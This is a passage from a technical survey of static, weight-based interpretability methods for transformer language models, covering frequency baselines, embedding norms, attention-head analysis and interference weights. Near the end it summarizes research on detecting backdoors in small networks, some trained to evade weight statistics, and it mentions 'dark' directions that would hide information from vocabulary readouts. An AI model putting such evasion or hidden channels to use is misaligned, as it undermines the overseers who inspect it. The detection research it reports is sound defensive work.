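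A readout that lists "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" therefore isn't three independent pieces of evidence. To see how much of a list comes from geometry alone, one can take its top word, find that word's nearest neighbors by cosine similarity, and count how many of them appear in the rest of the list. The vectors should be folded if the readout applies the final normalization. They should also be centered, because a large shared component makes every pair of tokens look similar.

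### The fixed score from the final bias

A single matrix-vector product gives GPT-2's fixed scores, u_t · β, for all 50,257 tokens. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that in the smallest GPT-2 these scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in a reconstruction of the training corpus.

They also tested what the term does by running GPT-2 on 5,000 held-out sequences with and without β. In each case, they averaged the model's predicted probabilities and computed the KL divergence between that average and the corpus frequencies. The KL divergence is 0 when two distributions match. They measured perplexity too, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

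| GPT-2 size | Divergence with β | Divergence without β | Perplexity with β | Perplexity without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The smallest model depends heavily on β to match word frequency, but the two largest barely do. A result about β in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence about larger models, even within the same family.

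The numbers also change with further training, so the baseline has to come from the same checkpoint as the measurement. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and the correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Frequency also affects the angles between token vectors. Removing the direction of β from BERT base's token vectors lowered their average cosine similarity from 0.15 to 0.09. Part of the similarity between two token vectors may only reflect that the tokens are about equally common.

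### Models whose final normalization has no bias

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting its mean and has no β, so these models have no fixed score u_t · β. They may still have a preference for common words, because W_U can store one by itself.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) recover that preference in *The Direction of Ignorance* from W_U and a table of word counts, without a forward pass. Their procedure is an ordinary regression:

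1. Run the model's tokenizer over a public corpus and count each token.
2. Keep the most frequent 70% of the vocabulary and take the logarithm of each token's share of the total, ℓ_t.
3. Subtract the mean from the ℓ_t, and the mean vector from the u_t.
4. Find the vector d that minimizes the sum of (ℓ_t − u_t · d)² over these centered values.

The number u_t · d is then a frequency score for token t. They use the unfolded W_U because they compare d with final vectors that already include the multipliers. The fit was good in all four model families, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 0.77 to 0.83 in Gemma 3, 0.81 in two Qwen 2.5 models, and 0.75 to 0.81 in Pythia.

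Least squares always returns a single direction, so only the high R² is evidence that W_U encodes frequency. A regression with thousands of coefficients also fits some noise. Llama 3.1-405B has 16,384 coordinates and the fit uses about 90,000 tokens, so a random matrix of the same width would reach an R² of about 0.18, compared with 0.05 for one as wide as the 8B model. This explains part of the larger model's higher score (0.915, compared with 0.856) but very little of either score. Fitting d on half of the tokens and testing it on the rest would remove the problem.

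The regression score u_t · d also differs from u_t · β, which enters every prediction at full strength. In a Llama model, the amount of u_t · d in a prediction depends on how far the final vector points along d. Liu and colleagues call this amount λ, scaled so that 1 means the full frequency distribution and 0 means none. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew, but it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. In Llama 3.1-70B it dropped below zero, which makes common words less likely. The scores u_t · d are static, but their weight in a prediction depends on the run. A readout that correlates with them may therefore reflect that the text gives the model little context to go on.

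λ does affect behavior. Scaling it to 65% of its value at every generated token removed 14.3% of the errors Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made on 1,536 school mathematics problems, while changes of the same size along a random direction only did harm. The evidence for a general benefit is weaker. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested improved at their best setting, but picking the best of several settings favors a positive result, and only two of the gains were statistically significant.

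Removing d from a vector doesn't remove all frequency information from its scores, either. The remainder is perpendicular to d in the residual stream, but W_U stretches some directions more than others, so the remainder's scores can still correlate with u_t · d across the vocabulary. To control for frequency completely, it is better to include log frequency as a separate variable in the comparison.

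### The singular directions of W_U

A singular value decomposition of W_U gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly W_U responds to it. Moving the final vector one unit along a direction changes the list of logits by a vector of length σ. With tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand coordinates, the method that takes the least compute is to multiply the centered and folded matrix by its own transpose and find the eigenvectors of the small square matrix that results. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values.

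A small movement along the leading directions changes the logits a great deal, so noise in an intermediate vector will tend to produce the same few groups of words. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" because they barely affect the logits. In Llama 2, some attention heads and MLPs have weights suited to writing to or reading from these directions. A layer could use them to pass information to a later layer, and a readout through W_U would show almost none of it.

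Frequent tokens may be tied to both ends of the unembedding matrix's singular value spectrum. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, solved for the vector whose logits best match the logarithm of corpus frequency, much as Liu and colleagues do. They then removed one singular direction at a time and measured the relative change in the logits of the 100 most common tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, removing directions at the two ends of the spectrum caused by far the largest changes. The logits of infrequent and randomly chosen tokens changed much less.

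The missing centering step makes this hard to interpret. Logarithms of frequencies are all negative, so the fitted vector has to reproduce a large offset shared by every token as well as the differences between tokens. Removing a direction that carries only the offset changes every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the measure divides by the size of the original logits, which are closest to zero for common tokens, so the offset would appear to affect those tokens most. Repeating the test with both sides centered would show how much of the pattern remains. The finding has some support, because filtering out both ends of the spectrum improved these models' text embeddings by up to 14.1% on a standard benchmark. Those directions therefore seem to contain something that interferes with how the embeddings represent meaning.

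Sometimes single coordinates show a link to token frequency without any decomposition. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with unusually large activations. In Pythia-12B and most of the other models it studied, frequent tokens tend to have higher unembedding values in those coordinates. Correlating each column of W_U with log token frequency is a quick way to find coordinates linked to frequency.

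### Input-embedding norm and frequency

The input norm, ‖e_t‖, is the length of token t's vector e_t in W_E. Its Spearman correlation with token frequency is 0.68 in Qwen3.8-27B, but the relation differs from model to model. Because the developers haven't published their training data, Zhang and colleagues estimated frequencies from 540 MB of public text, weighted by an assumed training mixture. For untrained rows, they used the padding that developers add to round up the size of the matrix, or reserved tokens where a model has no padding.

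| Model | Norm of untrained rows | Median norm of ordinary tokens | Token frequency at which the norm peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 | about 1 in 180,000 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | about 1 in 56,000 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 | no peak in the observed range |

The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, but the norm peaks at a very different token frequency in each. Beyond the peak, the same norm can belong to a rare token or a very common one. When Zhang and colleagues used norms to estimate how often the models had seen certain tokens, they came within a factor of 4 of the corpus estimate for Qwen3.8-27B and within about 12% for MiniMax. For the other two models, the estimates were 50 to 60 times too low because most of the tokens were past the peak.

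Older findings have the opposite sign. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens have markedly smaller norms than rare ones. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), a token's count correlates at −0.63 with the variance of its embedding's entries, which is closely related to the squared norm. The direction of this relation can't be assumed without plotting it for the model at hand. If the curve rises and then falls, comparing tokens of nearly equal norm is safer than using a partial correlation.

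According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), only the 100 most common words end up with embeddings uncorrelated with their random starting values. For rarer words, W_E still contains some noise from before training.

### Norm and information content

A norm can encode more than frequency. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) studied skip-gram embeddings, static vectors trained to predict which words appear near each other. They defined a word's information gain as the KL divergence between the distribution of words that appear near it and the overall distribution of words. A word like "the" has low information gain because it can appear near almost anything, while a technical term has high information gain. The squared norm of a word's embedding tracked its information gain even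 after they removed the effects of frequency.

The noise calculation above helps explain why the relevant quantity is the squared norm. In a softmax model, a word's vector gives a score to every possible neighbor, and those scores shift the distribution of neighbors away from the overall distribution. For small shifts, the KL divergence between the two is about half the variance of the scores. Doubling the vector's length doubles every score, which quadruples the variance. The theory extends to any network with a softmax output, although the direct evidence is for static embeddings. A readout that favors tokens with long embeddings may therefore favor informative words, and controlling for the norm could remove something the researcher wanted to measure.

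The model makes limited use of the input norm. Most current models normalize the vector before the first attention layer, so doubling the length of a token's embedding doesn't change that layer's input. The length still determines how much of the residual stream the embedding makes up once later layers add their outputs. Normalization also doesn't remove frequency information, since *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* could still extract token counts from the normalized vectors.

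### Finding under-trained tokens

Input norms are most reliable for identifying tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. Such tokens arise because developers often build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a fragment of internet text that became notorious for causing bizarre answers. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, recommend one indicator for models with tied embeddings, where W_E and W_U are the same matrix, and another for models without them.

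In an untied model, the indicator is the norm of the token's input embedding. The embedding of a token absent from the training data receives no gradient, so it stays at its small initial value, or shrinks toward zero if training uses weight decay. The norm doesn't work as an indicator in a tied model, because every training step also lowers the logits of all tokens except the correct one, which pushes the vectors of unseen tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and rank the rest of the vocabulary by cosine distance to that average.

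They then prompted each model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates, and confirmed a token if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. The share they confirmed ranged from 6 of 1,280 candidates in Jamba to 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. For OLMo v1.7, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in the vocabulary and found 191 failures, compared with 175 in the top 2%, so the indicator missed few.

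Tokens that stand for single bytes confirm this. Thirteen byte values can never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Among the 128 byte tokens outside the basic English character set, Zhang and colleagues found that exactly these thirteen had norms far below the trained range in all four models. Three other bytes never appeared in the researchers' 540 MB text sample, but the norms of their tokens showed that the models had seen them in training, so the weights were a better guide to rare tokens than the sample was.

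The norm indicator depends on training details that developers don't always document. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo note that it requires an indicator based on output vectors instead. Pythia's training applied decay only to weights in use at each step, so its unseen tokens have low norms that aren't close to zero. In MiniCPM5-2B, the reserved rows are exactly zero, while the thirteen impossible bytes have norms between 0.03 and 0.33, so a threshold based on the reserved rows would miss all thirteen.

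The main use of these methods for baselines is to remove padding and unseen tokens from the vocabulary. These tokens share a direction in W_U, so keeping thousands of them shifts the mean vector and can add a large singular direction unrelated to language.

### Tied embeddings and the direct path

GPT-2, BERT, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4B parameters tie their input and output embeddings. Larger Qwen3 models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 don't. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by fitting a linear map between their matrices and measuring how well each token's vectors matched. The tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The two versions were trained on different editions of the same dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia also found that the tied matrix was closer to the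 untied output matrix. An "input embedding" baseline in a tied model therefore mostly measures what the matrix learned for producing output.

Tying also constrains the direct path W_U W_E, the table that maps the current token directly to a prediction. The full table has billions of entries, but a context-free baseline needs only the column for the current token t, which gives each possible next token w the score v_w · e_t. The final normalization divides all these scores by the same number s, so their ranking doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In a model with β, a larger s gives the fixed scores u_w · β more weight, so the ranking does depend on s, and the baseline needs a typical value of s from real runs. If the baseline reproduces a readout's top words, the current token was enough to predict them.

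With tied embeddings and RMSNorm, the score of w after t is the sum of γ_i · e_wi · e_ti over all coordinates. Swapping w and t doesn't change this sum, so the direct path raises "New" after "York" exactly as much as "York" after "New". When w and t are the same token and the multipliers γ_i are positive, every term is positive, so the direct path also tends to predict that the current token will repeat. Untied models have no such built-in preference. In the untied OLMo-1B, a token's input and output vectors are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012 before any fitted map. Elhage and colleagues' example of a direct path that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" works best in an untied model. With tied matrices and RMSNorm, the direct path would also predict "Barack" after "Obama", and later layers would have to cancel that prediction.

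## Predicting what heads, neurons and features do from their parameters

Elhage and colleagues' fixed tables describe the attention heads of a one-layer transformer without MLPs. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this idea to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2. With e_t for a token's input embedding and u_w for another token's unembedding vector, the weights give four kinds of score:

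| Part | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, QK | (W_Q e_s) · (W_K e_t) | how strongly token s would attend to token t |
| Attention head, OV | u_w · (W_O W_V e_t) | how much attending to token t would raise token w |
| Neuron or feature, input vector k | k · e_t | how strongly token t would activate it |
| Neuron or feature, output vector v | u_w · v | how much it would raise token w once active |

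Computing these scores without a text requires two assumptions. The first, for any score containing e_t, is that the component receives the token's embedding unchanged, although earlier layers have usually added to it. The second, for any score containing u_w, is that the component's output reaches the unembedding unchanged, although later layers may respond to it or cancel it.

Dar and colleagues also leave out normalization, arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. The learned multipliers γ do change the direction, so folding them in is safer. Even without them, the scores contain information about the model. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge movie reviews, the changes in its weights projected to words that express opinions about movies. They also used the shared vocabulary to transfer a trained sentiment classifier's weights to a different model. In 30% of cases,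 the resulting model reached 70% accuracy on movie reviews with no further training.

### What a head writes when it attends to a token

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method based on the OV scores. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, MAPS takes a list of pairs such as France and Paris, computes the OV scores for each country, and counts how often the capital is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head counts as implementing the relation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs. The copying score works the same way, except that each token is paired with itself and must rank first. For Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary, the cutoffs are the top 25 for relations and the top 3 for copying.

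In five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva pass each embedding through the first MLP before computing the scores. The result is closer to what later heads receive and still depends only on the token.

Since 15% is a low threshold, they also ran MAPS on random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as each layer's real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

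To compare these static scores with what heads do in operation, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and counted how often each head's output promoted the right token. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the static and actual scores correlated at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for finding a word's last letter. That last correlation rose to 0.67 when they forced every head to attend only to the word in question. For copying in Pythia 12B, the same restriction raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. Much of the error therefore came from heads attending to other words, which the OV scores can't predict.

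They also silenced the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 of them, and measured the effect on questions that require it. Some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Without its heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to the following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
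| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Object to its category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The random heads came from anywhere in the model, while the heads that MAPS selects are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so depth could explain some of the difference. The last column is a better control. It shows that the heads for capitals mattered little for other tasks, though the heads for comparatives were less specialized. These results are strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model uses, not just heads whose weights look meaningful.

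Elhelo and Geva also use MAPS to look for a head's function without a list of relations. Ranking tokens by their largest OV scores would favor those with long embeddings, so they rank tokens by how much the head stretches their embeddings, ‖W_O W_V e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖. In GPT-2 XL, the sets of tokens selected by the two methods overlapped by about 1% on average. They then used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in what each head would write for its 30 top-ranked tokens, and it found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head turned "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". GPT-4o's judgments of whether a pattern existed matched those of human judges in 80% of cases.

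### Which heads feed which

MAPS does not use the QK scores, so it predicts what a head writes after attending to a token but not whether the head attends to it. In later layers, attention depends heavily on what earlier heads have written, and some static methods try to predict these connections between heads directly.

The Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues multiplies the matrices of an earlier and a later head and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* argues that a few strong directions can dominate this score. The projection kernel depends only on which directions the earlier head can write to and the later head can read from. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between these two subspaces. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 dimensions, so the maximum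 is 64, and two random subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream would score about 5.3.

The two methods ranked pairs of heads similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either score, which a researcher would probably examine first, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. Several of the connections that the projection kernel scored highest matched ones found in earlier experiments that ran GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The method did worse on connections from one head's output to another's values, where only one of the top 20 joined two heads with known roles. The other 19 may be real connections that nobody has tested, or they may have no effect.

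### Describing neurons and features by their output words

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that a neuron's input vector matches recognizable patterns in the training text, while its output vector, projected onto the vocabulary, favors certain next tokens. These were often tokens that tend to follow the pattern, especially in the upper layers. The same projection works for an SAE feature, whose output vector is its entry in the dictionary.

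The usual way to label a feature is to collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this with a label based only on the 50 tokens that the output vector promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. They gave both kinds of label two tests:

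- For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated it more on average.
- For the output test, the experimenters artificially amplified the feature while the model wrote text. A judge then had to pick that text out of three sets, using only the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

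Labels from activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from the weights. Even a useless label should pass about half the time for neurons, so labels from the weights did only moderately well. On the output test, labels from the weights did better than labels from activating texts, with 56.5% against 49.2% for SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Labels that used both sources generally did best on both tests.

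The two sources can complement each other. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition, and its output vector promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either source alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels by hand for 100 features and found them similar in 41%, complementary in 23% and unrelated in 13%. In the remaining 23%, the label from the weights was a more general version of the other. They included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement across all features is probably lower.

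Static labels can also help with features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built about 1,600 prompts for each. Most of the prompts combined tokens from the output projection or from a similar method that needs a few forward passes. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% in MLP layers. A feature can therefore look dead only because the researchers' text sample lacked words that activate it. The 62% does not measure the projection's accuracy, though, because with so many prompts per feature, some successes may be luck.

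### A feature for "all"

Input vectors are harder to interpret than output vectors, because a neuron or feature in a late layer receives much more than token embeddings. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, address this with a method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer using a large set of sparse features. Each transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector, so the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

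activation of the earlier feature × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector)

The product in brackets is a virtual weight, so only the activation depends on the text.

WeightLens starts from the first layer. For each feature, it collects the tokens whose embeddings match the feature's input vector unusually well. It also finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights into the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps those that activate the feature. Because of this last step, WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, but its descriptions can still cover only effects that need no context.

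A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that activates on the word "all" shows why features in earlier layers matter. The tokens that best matched its input vector were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it. But it has a very large virtual weight from a feature in layer 18, whose best matches were "All", "all" and "ALL". Golimblevskaia and colleagues then traced the model's computation on "The team completed all" and found that the layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature's activation, while the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 directly.

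So the feature responded to the embedding of "all", but the projection ranked irrelevant tokens higher. Presumably "Penh" doesn't activate the feature because it lacks the second contribution, from layer 18. Someone using the embedding projection alone as a baseline would have concluded that the feature's response to "all" couldn't come from the token itself.

Many large virtual weights are interference weights, which have no useful effect on real text. The single-token check removes many of these, but it also removes some real connections. For example, one layer-3 feature activates on code that draws plots and has a strong link from an earlier feature for words like "plotted". Those words don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own, so WeightLens described it only by "receptor", an unrelated word that does.

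WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, its descriptions identified what triggers a feature about as well as descriptions based on activating texts, or better, but they covered less of what the feature responds to.

### A token table for each layer

Another way to improve on e_t is to measure a token's representation at a given layer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, places each token at the same position in 16 different texts and averages the vectors that enter the layer's MLP, which gives a table with one vector per token per layer. Building the table requires forward passes, so it isn't a weight-only baseline, but it is close to context-free because averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text.

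Oskin tested the table on a 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he measured which 8 of 512 common tokens activated it most on average in a separate set of texts. Predictions from the neuron's input vector and the layer's table matched 58.9% of these tokens, compared with 7% for the ordinary vocabulary projection and 1.6% for chance.

The test is easier than it sounds because multiplying a neuron's input vector by the average of real inputs for a token gives exactly the neuron's average input for that token. Only the effect of the activation function and the variation between texts are left to predict. More surprisingly, the match became worse than chance when Oskin asked for the top 256 tokens instead of the top 8. This happens because the activation function, GELU, turns an input of −0.75 into about −0.17 but an input of −3 into nearly 0, which partly reverses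 the order among tokens that don't activate the neuron. The values that attention heads read don't pass through such a function, and their match stayed at 84% or above for lists of up to half the candidates.

Neurons can be easier to interpret from their weights in a poorly trained model than in a well-trained one. Three of Oskin's eight training runs failed to converge properly. On a similar measure, neurons' weights matched their behavior in 41% to 49% of cases in those runs, compared with 34% to 38% in the five successful ones.

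### How a neuron's two vectors fit together

Projecting a neuron's input and output vectors separately misses how they relate. A neuron amplifies the signal that activated it if its output vector points along its input vector, and weakens that signal if the two point in opposite directions, whatever words the output vector promotes. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) measure this with the dot product of the two vectors, after adjusting the input vector for normalization and for how the neuron typically responds on sample text. In the models they trained, they could also read the sign of this product from the weights alone.

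In three models with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons opposed their own input, compared with half at random initialization. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5%. To check that training had created this pairing, Oh and colleagues kept all the vectors but shuffled which output vector went with which input vector. None of 999 shuffles produced as much symmetry between what a layer reads and what it writes as the trained pairing. The pattern did not develop in models trained on text with scrambled word order.

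Oh and colleagues found that most neurons act mainly by changing what later layers read, and that only a few directly affect the next-token scores. A neuron's top words may therefore accurately describe u_w · v but have little to do with the neuron's role. For such neurons, the sign of the coupling is a useful static prediction, but it is less reliable in models with gated MLPs, which include most recent models, because the gate can reverse the sign of a neuron's response.

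### Language models that read weights

All of these methods require the researcher to choose in advance which products to compute. A more ambitious approach is to give a language model the raw weights and ask it what the network does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

Kabra and colleagues first trained a language model to predict a small network's output from the network's weights and an input. When the language model had to compute a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stopped at 45%. A classifier that used only the input and ignored the MLP's weights scored 45.1%, so the language model had probably learned to ignore the weights too. Accuracy reached 99% only after they split the task into five steps, with the language model doing the matrix multiplications and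 ordinary code doing the rest.

They then trained a version to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as inactive neurons, and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen output whenever a trigger token appears. None of the training examples contained a backdoor. The scores below give the probability that a network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline is a simple statistic based on the attention heads' value and output matrices.

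| Backdoor | Simple statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to evade weight statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Same, but trained in only weakly | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |

Across all four types, the oracle scored 0.81. On a set containing only first-position triggers, it averaged 0.93, and a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors also flagged 20% of the clean networks. The oracle's advantage is that it works moderately well on every type, although the simple statistic did slightly better on the easiest one. Nobody has shown that the method works on networks of realistic size.

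Detecting that something is odd is also easier than identifying a network's task. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) gave three language models the 2,730 weights of small networks that classify brain recordings (EEG) and asked them to choose each network's task from six options. GLM-5.3 did best, scoring 0.33, twice the chance rate of 0.17. But it also scored 0.29 on control networks with random weights or shuffled training labels, which had no real task to find.

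The options help explain this, because only three of the six were real tasks from the dataset. A language model that recognized the dataset and always named the same real task would be right a third of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar. It usually recognized the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then picked the best-known task. The 18 runs on trained networks and 8 on controls were too few to rule out a small ability to read the task from the weights, but the score of 0.33 is no evidence for one.

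The same study found that Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could repair some planted faults without feedback on the network's accuracy. When a fault was visible in the weights, such as a filter multiplied by 20, they recovered at least 94% of the lost accuracy. They failed when the weights still looked normal, for example after the experimenters swapped the network's two outputs.

### Early layers, late layers and the middle

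Predicting what activates a component works best near the embeddings, where few layers have altered the token's vector. WeightLens finds many features in early layers that activate reliably on particular tokens. Oskin measured how much of the variation in what attention heads read at a position comes from the token there rather than from its context. The token's share was 100% in the first layer and between 61% and 98% in later layers.

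Predictions of what a component promotes work best in later layers. Labels from output vectors do poorly on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test in early layers and improve with depth. In Oskin's 12-layer model, output vectors first beat chance at layer 8. Oh and colleagues found a few neurons that act directly on next-token scores, mostly in the last layers. For heads, which involve both kinds of prediction, the best layers are a little earlier. GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of those in the earliest and last layers.

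WeightLens can describe a smaller share of features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in their other layers, but GPT-2 doesn't show this drop. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the newer models encode position, but they haven't tested this. Where WeightLens fails, labels from activating texts also tend to be poor, so these features may be hard to describe by any method.

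A failed static prediction is therefore weak evidence that a component depends on context. For the neurons in Oskin's model, the vocabulary projection missed 93% of the strongest tokens, yet most of those tokens could be predicted from the same weights with a better table of token vectors. Running the model on single tokens, or averaging over many contexts, shows how much the token alone can explain. This check is worth doing before crediting a mid-layer component with contextual computation.

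## Large weights that have no effect on real text

WeightLens has to run the model on its candidate tokens because many of the largest virtual weights connect unrelated features. These connections arise because a language model encodes more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Even a perfect dictionary of interpretable features wouldn't remove them.

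Suppose a model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. At most 256 vectors can all be perpendicular, so the token vectors have to overlap. Two random vectors in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.06, and the closest of 4,096 random vectors to any given one has a similarity of a little over 0.2. A virtual weight is a dot product of such vectors, so it is almost never zero, and some will be large by chance. Training can't correct these weights one at a time, because the table from current tokens to next tokens has 16.8 million entries while W_E and W_U have only 2.1 million parameters in total, so changing one entry changes many others.

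*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks where the researchers knew which connections the task required. They trained one such network twice from different random starting points. The required weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated across the two runs. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the required and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

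A model can tolerate a lot of this overlap because most features are rarely active. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is active on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that toy models avoid overlap between features that tend to occur together but accept it between features that don't. When features are correlated, a model can also arrange them so that the overlap strengthens the right signal, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Identifying an interference weight therefore requires measuring its effect on text.

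### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, made that measurement at Anthropic on a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It has the 256 dimensions and 4,096 tokens of the example above, four attention heads, and a context of 1,024 positions. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. The result was six families of virtual weights:

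| Family | What one weight gives | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | how much the current token or position raises a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | how much the current token or position activates a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | how much an active feature raises a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | how much attending to a token or position raises a possible next token | 83.9 million |
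| Tokens → OV → features | how much attending to a token or position activates a feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | how strongly one token or position attends to another | 104.9 million |

The last three families are so large because each head has its own table. The expanded model has about 331 million weights, over 100 times as many as the original. It produces the same output as the original once a correction makes up for the transcoder's errors.

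### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit at one position in a text. Var_p is the variance of those amounts across the vocabulary, counting each token in proportion to its predicted probability p, and E is the average over the text. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. It approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. It comes from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes.

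For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j(1 − p_j)]

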